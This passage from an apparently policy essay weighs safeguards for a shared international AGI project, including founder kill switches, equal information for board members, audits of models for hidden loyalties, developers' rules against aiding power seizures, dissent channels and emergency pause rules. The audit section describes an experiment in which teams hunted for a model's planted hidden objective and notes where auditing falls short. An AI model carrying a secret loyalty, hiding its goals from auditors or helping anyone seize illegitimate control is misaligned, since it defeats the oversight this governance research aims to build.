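The nine founders' kill switches are meant for the period after decryption, in case the United States seizes the data centres. The plan doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, one loyal founder could stop a takeover, but one who was mistaken or angry could also shut down the whole project. If each founder independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly using the switch in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 37 percent. Requiring two founders to use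 their switches would cut it to about 7 percent.

The switches also conflict with good security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends disconnecting the data centres from outside networks, which would rule out a remote switch. Even the president would have to order a shutdown through someone on the site. In an international project, a remote switch would give hackers a way in, while a person inside an American building could be arrested before reaching the switch. The host could also repair and restart the machines later.

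The other founders' strongest protection may be that half of the computing power would be outside the United States. That half would still exist whatever happened to the switches, but it would be useful only if the founders who controlled it also had a working model.

### Giving every member the same information

Members who hold keys still need to know what they are approving. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would give the board the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors. Technical teams would report regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous capability.

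For urgent news, the proposal takes a US intelligence system called CRITIC as its model. In its first year, beginning in 1959, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, the National Security Agency sent each message to all recipients at once. Simultaneous delivery would help a shared leadership because no member would get the news before the others. But only the agency could transmit the messages, and whoever had that job in an AGI project could withhold one.

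The nuclear board's experience suggests that a legal right to information is not enough. Its founding law requires the Department of Energy to give it "prompt and unfettered access". Yet in the summer of 2026 the chair of what appears to be the same board told Congress that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). An AGI board with binding powers could respond more strongly, by withholding approval until it received the information.

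Members would also need access to the AI itself. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends sharing access to powerful systems among several independent groups so that no small group has a monopoly. Shared access would let members check the leader's claims with tools as good as his. But it would also give spies and thieves more targets, and a member could use it to prepare his own takeover.

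### Audits for hidden loyalties

The same report recommends auditing models for secret loyalties. Auditors can search the training data for suspicious examples, test how a model behaves when one person's interests conflict with the law, and look for signs of a hidden goal in its internal workings. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed, which shows why auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. The overall result is encouraging, but the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and nobody had tried very hard to hide it from experts.

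*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes separating the internal audit team from the team that estimates risk, so that the people measuring the danger would not also be managing it. It also suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. These auditors would look mainly for safety failures, but could also look for hidden loyalties. They would need protection from dismissal, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

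### Rules for the AI itself

AI developers have begun to write rules against their models helping people seize power. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not every specialised one. OpenAI's late-2025 rules are less specific about coups but prohibit using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

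Unlike most of the features described here, these rules are in use. But a published rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and the company that wrote the rule can change it. The nine-country plan's voting rule for major decisions would make such a change harder.

The legitimacy of an order can also be hard to judge. A soldier might reasonably have obeyed the decree that gave Bonaparte his command on 18 Brumaire, but an AI that checked the articles cited in the decree would have found that they did not allow the appointment. The next day's order would have been harder to judge, because the president of the Five Hundred himself asked the soldiers to clear its hall. Requiring the AI to wait for a vote of the full chamber might have worked, but in a real emergency the same rule could prevent a lawful rescue.

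### Dissent channels

Staff will often notice a problem before the board does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends giving them channels that must resolve a concern rather than merely report it. Its main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews a technical disagreement, ideally without anyone from the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. In an AGI project, a representative could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

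Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and the legal protection is uncertain. US law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger may be hard to prove when a model hasn't yet done harm. The proposal would therefore protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up will make a catastrophe less likely.

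A channel for reporting safety concerns would also need to cover attempts to seize power. Staff should be able to report, for example, that a leader had obtained private access to a stronger model. The channel depends on staff noticing such things, so it would become less useful as AI took over their work, unless the AI could raise concerns as well.

### Arrangements that expire

Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent arrangements of five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest. This gives the weaker members a chance to renegotiate without rebelling.

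Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled the plan, provides some precedent for this. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, when the United States held a stake of about 61 percent. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited American voting power. But the comparison is fairly weak, because communications satellites were never likely to make the United States permanently stronger than its partners.

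The clause has two gaps. The draft lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI, so a member that wanted more time could try to influence the committee and delay the start of the five years. The draft also sets no fallback if the members fail to agree. If the old rules continued, the strongest member would have little reason to negotiate. If the project dissolved, that member would still have half the data centres on its territory. A fallback that automatically cut the strongest member's voting share might work better, provided that member complied.

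### What is in use and what exists only on paper

Many of these features work somewhere, but hardly any of them yet protect shared control of advanced AI.

| Feature | In use elsewhere | In use for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Yes, at the Federal Reserve | On paper |
| Protection from dismissal | Yes, for Federal Reserve governors, but no longer for FTC commissioners | On paper, and doubtful for a US board |
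| Threshold control of keys | Yes, at ICANN | On paper |
| Kill switches shared by countries | No known example | On paper |
| Outside audits | Yes, in many industries | Partly. Under the White House accord, companies are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026. |
| Rules against helping to seize power | Yes, for soldiers and officials | Yes, in some developers' published rules |
| Dissent channels | Yes, at several US agencies | On paper for a government AGI project |
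| Interim clause | Yes, formerly at Intelsat | On paper |

### Deadlock and emergencies

Requiring more people to consent makes delay more likely. If each of nine key-holders can be reached within an hour 80 percent of the time, a group that needs six can assemble them about 91 percent of the time. If each can be reached only 60 percent of the time, this falls to 48 percent. Deputies would help, but they would also give an ambitious leader more people to bribe or threaten.

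A common safeguard is to make stopping easier than starting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that even a junior engineer could halt a training run through a designated contact, much as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision left to the board. The president could also order a halt. Resuming would need a supermajority of the board because it might be irreversible, while a simple majority could decide minor and reversible matters.

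Pausing seems sensible during training, where a few lost days usually do little harm, but less suitable once people depend on an AI system. Shutting down a model that was defending power grids against an attack could be more dangerous than leaving it on. A body might therefore let a few members authorise urgent defensive action for a day or two, with this authority lapsing unless the full group renewed it. The authority should not extend to changing the membership or the keys. A fixed end date would be important, since Switzerland's council was slow to give up its wartime powers even though all seven members shared them.

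Deadlock can also help someone who wants to rule alone. Before Gabriel Terra abolished Uruguay's council, he blamed it for preventing him from dealing with the Depression. A body that needs eight of nine votes for every decision would give a leader many such excuses. That is a good reason to reserve the highest thresholds for a few decisions, such as releasing the AI's weights or changing its basic instructions.

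Slow decisions are riskier when the project has competitors. Forethought's proposal would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, to give the project enough of a lead to pause for a few months. Without such a lead, even members who feared one another might agree to weaken their own vetoes to keep up with a rival.
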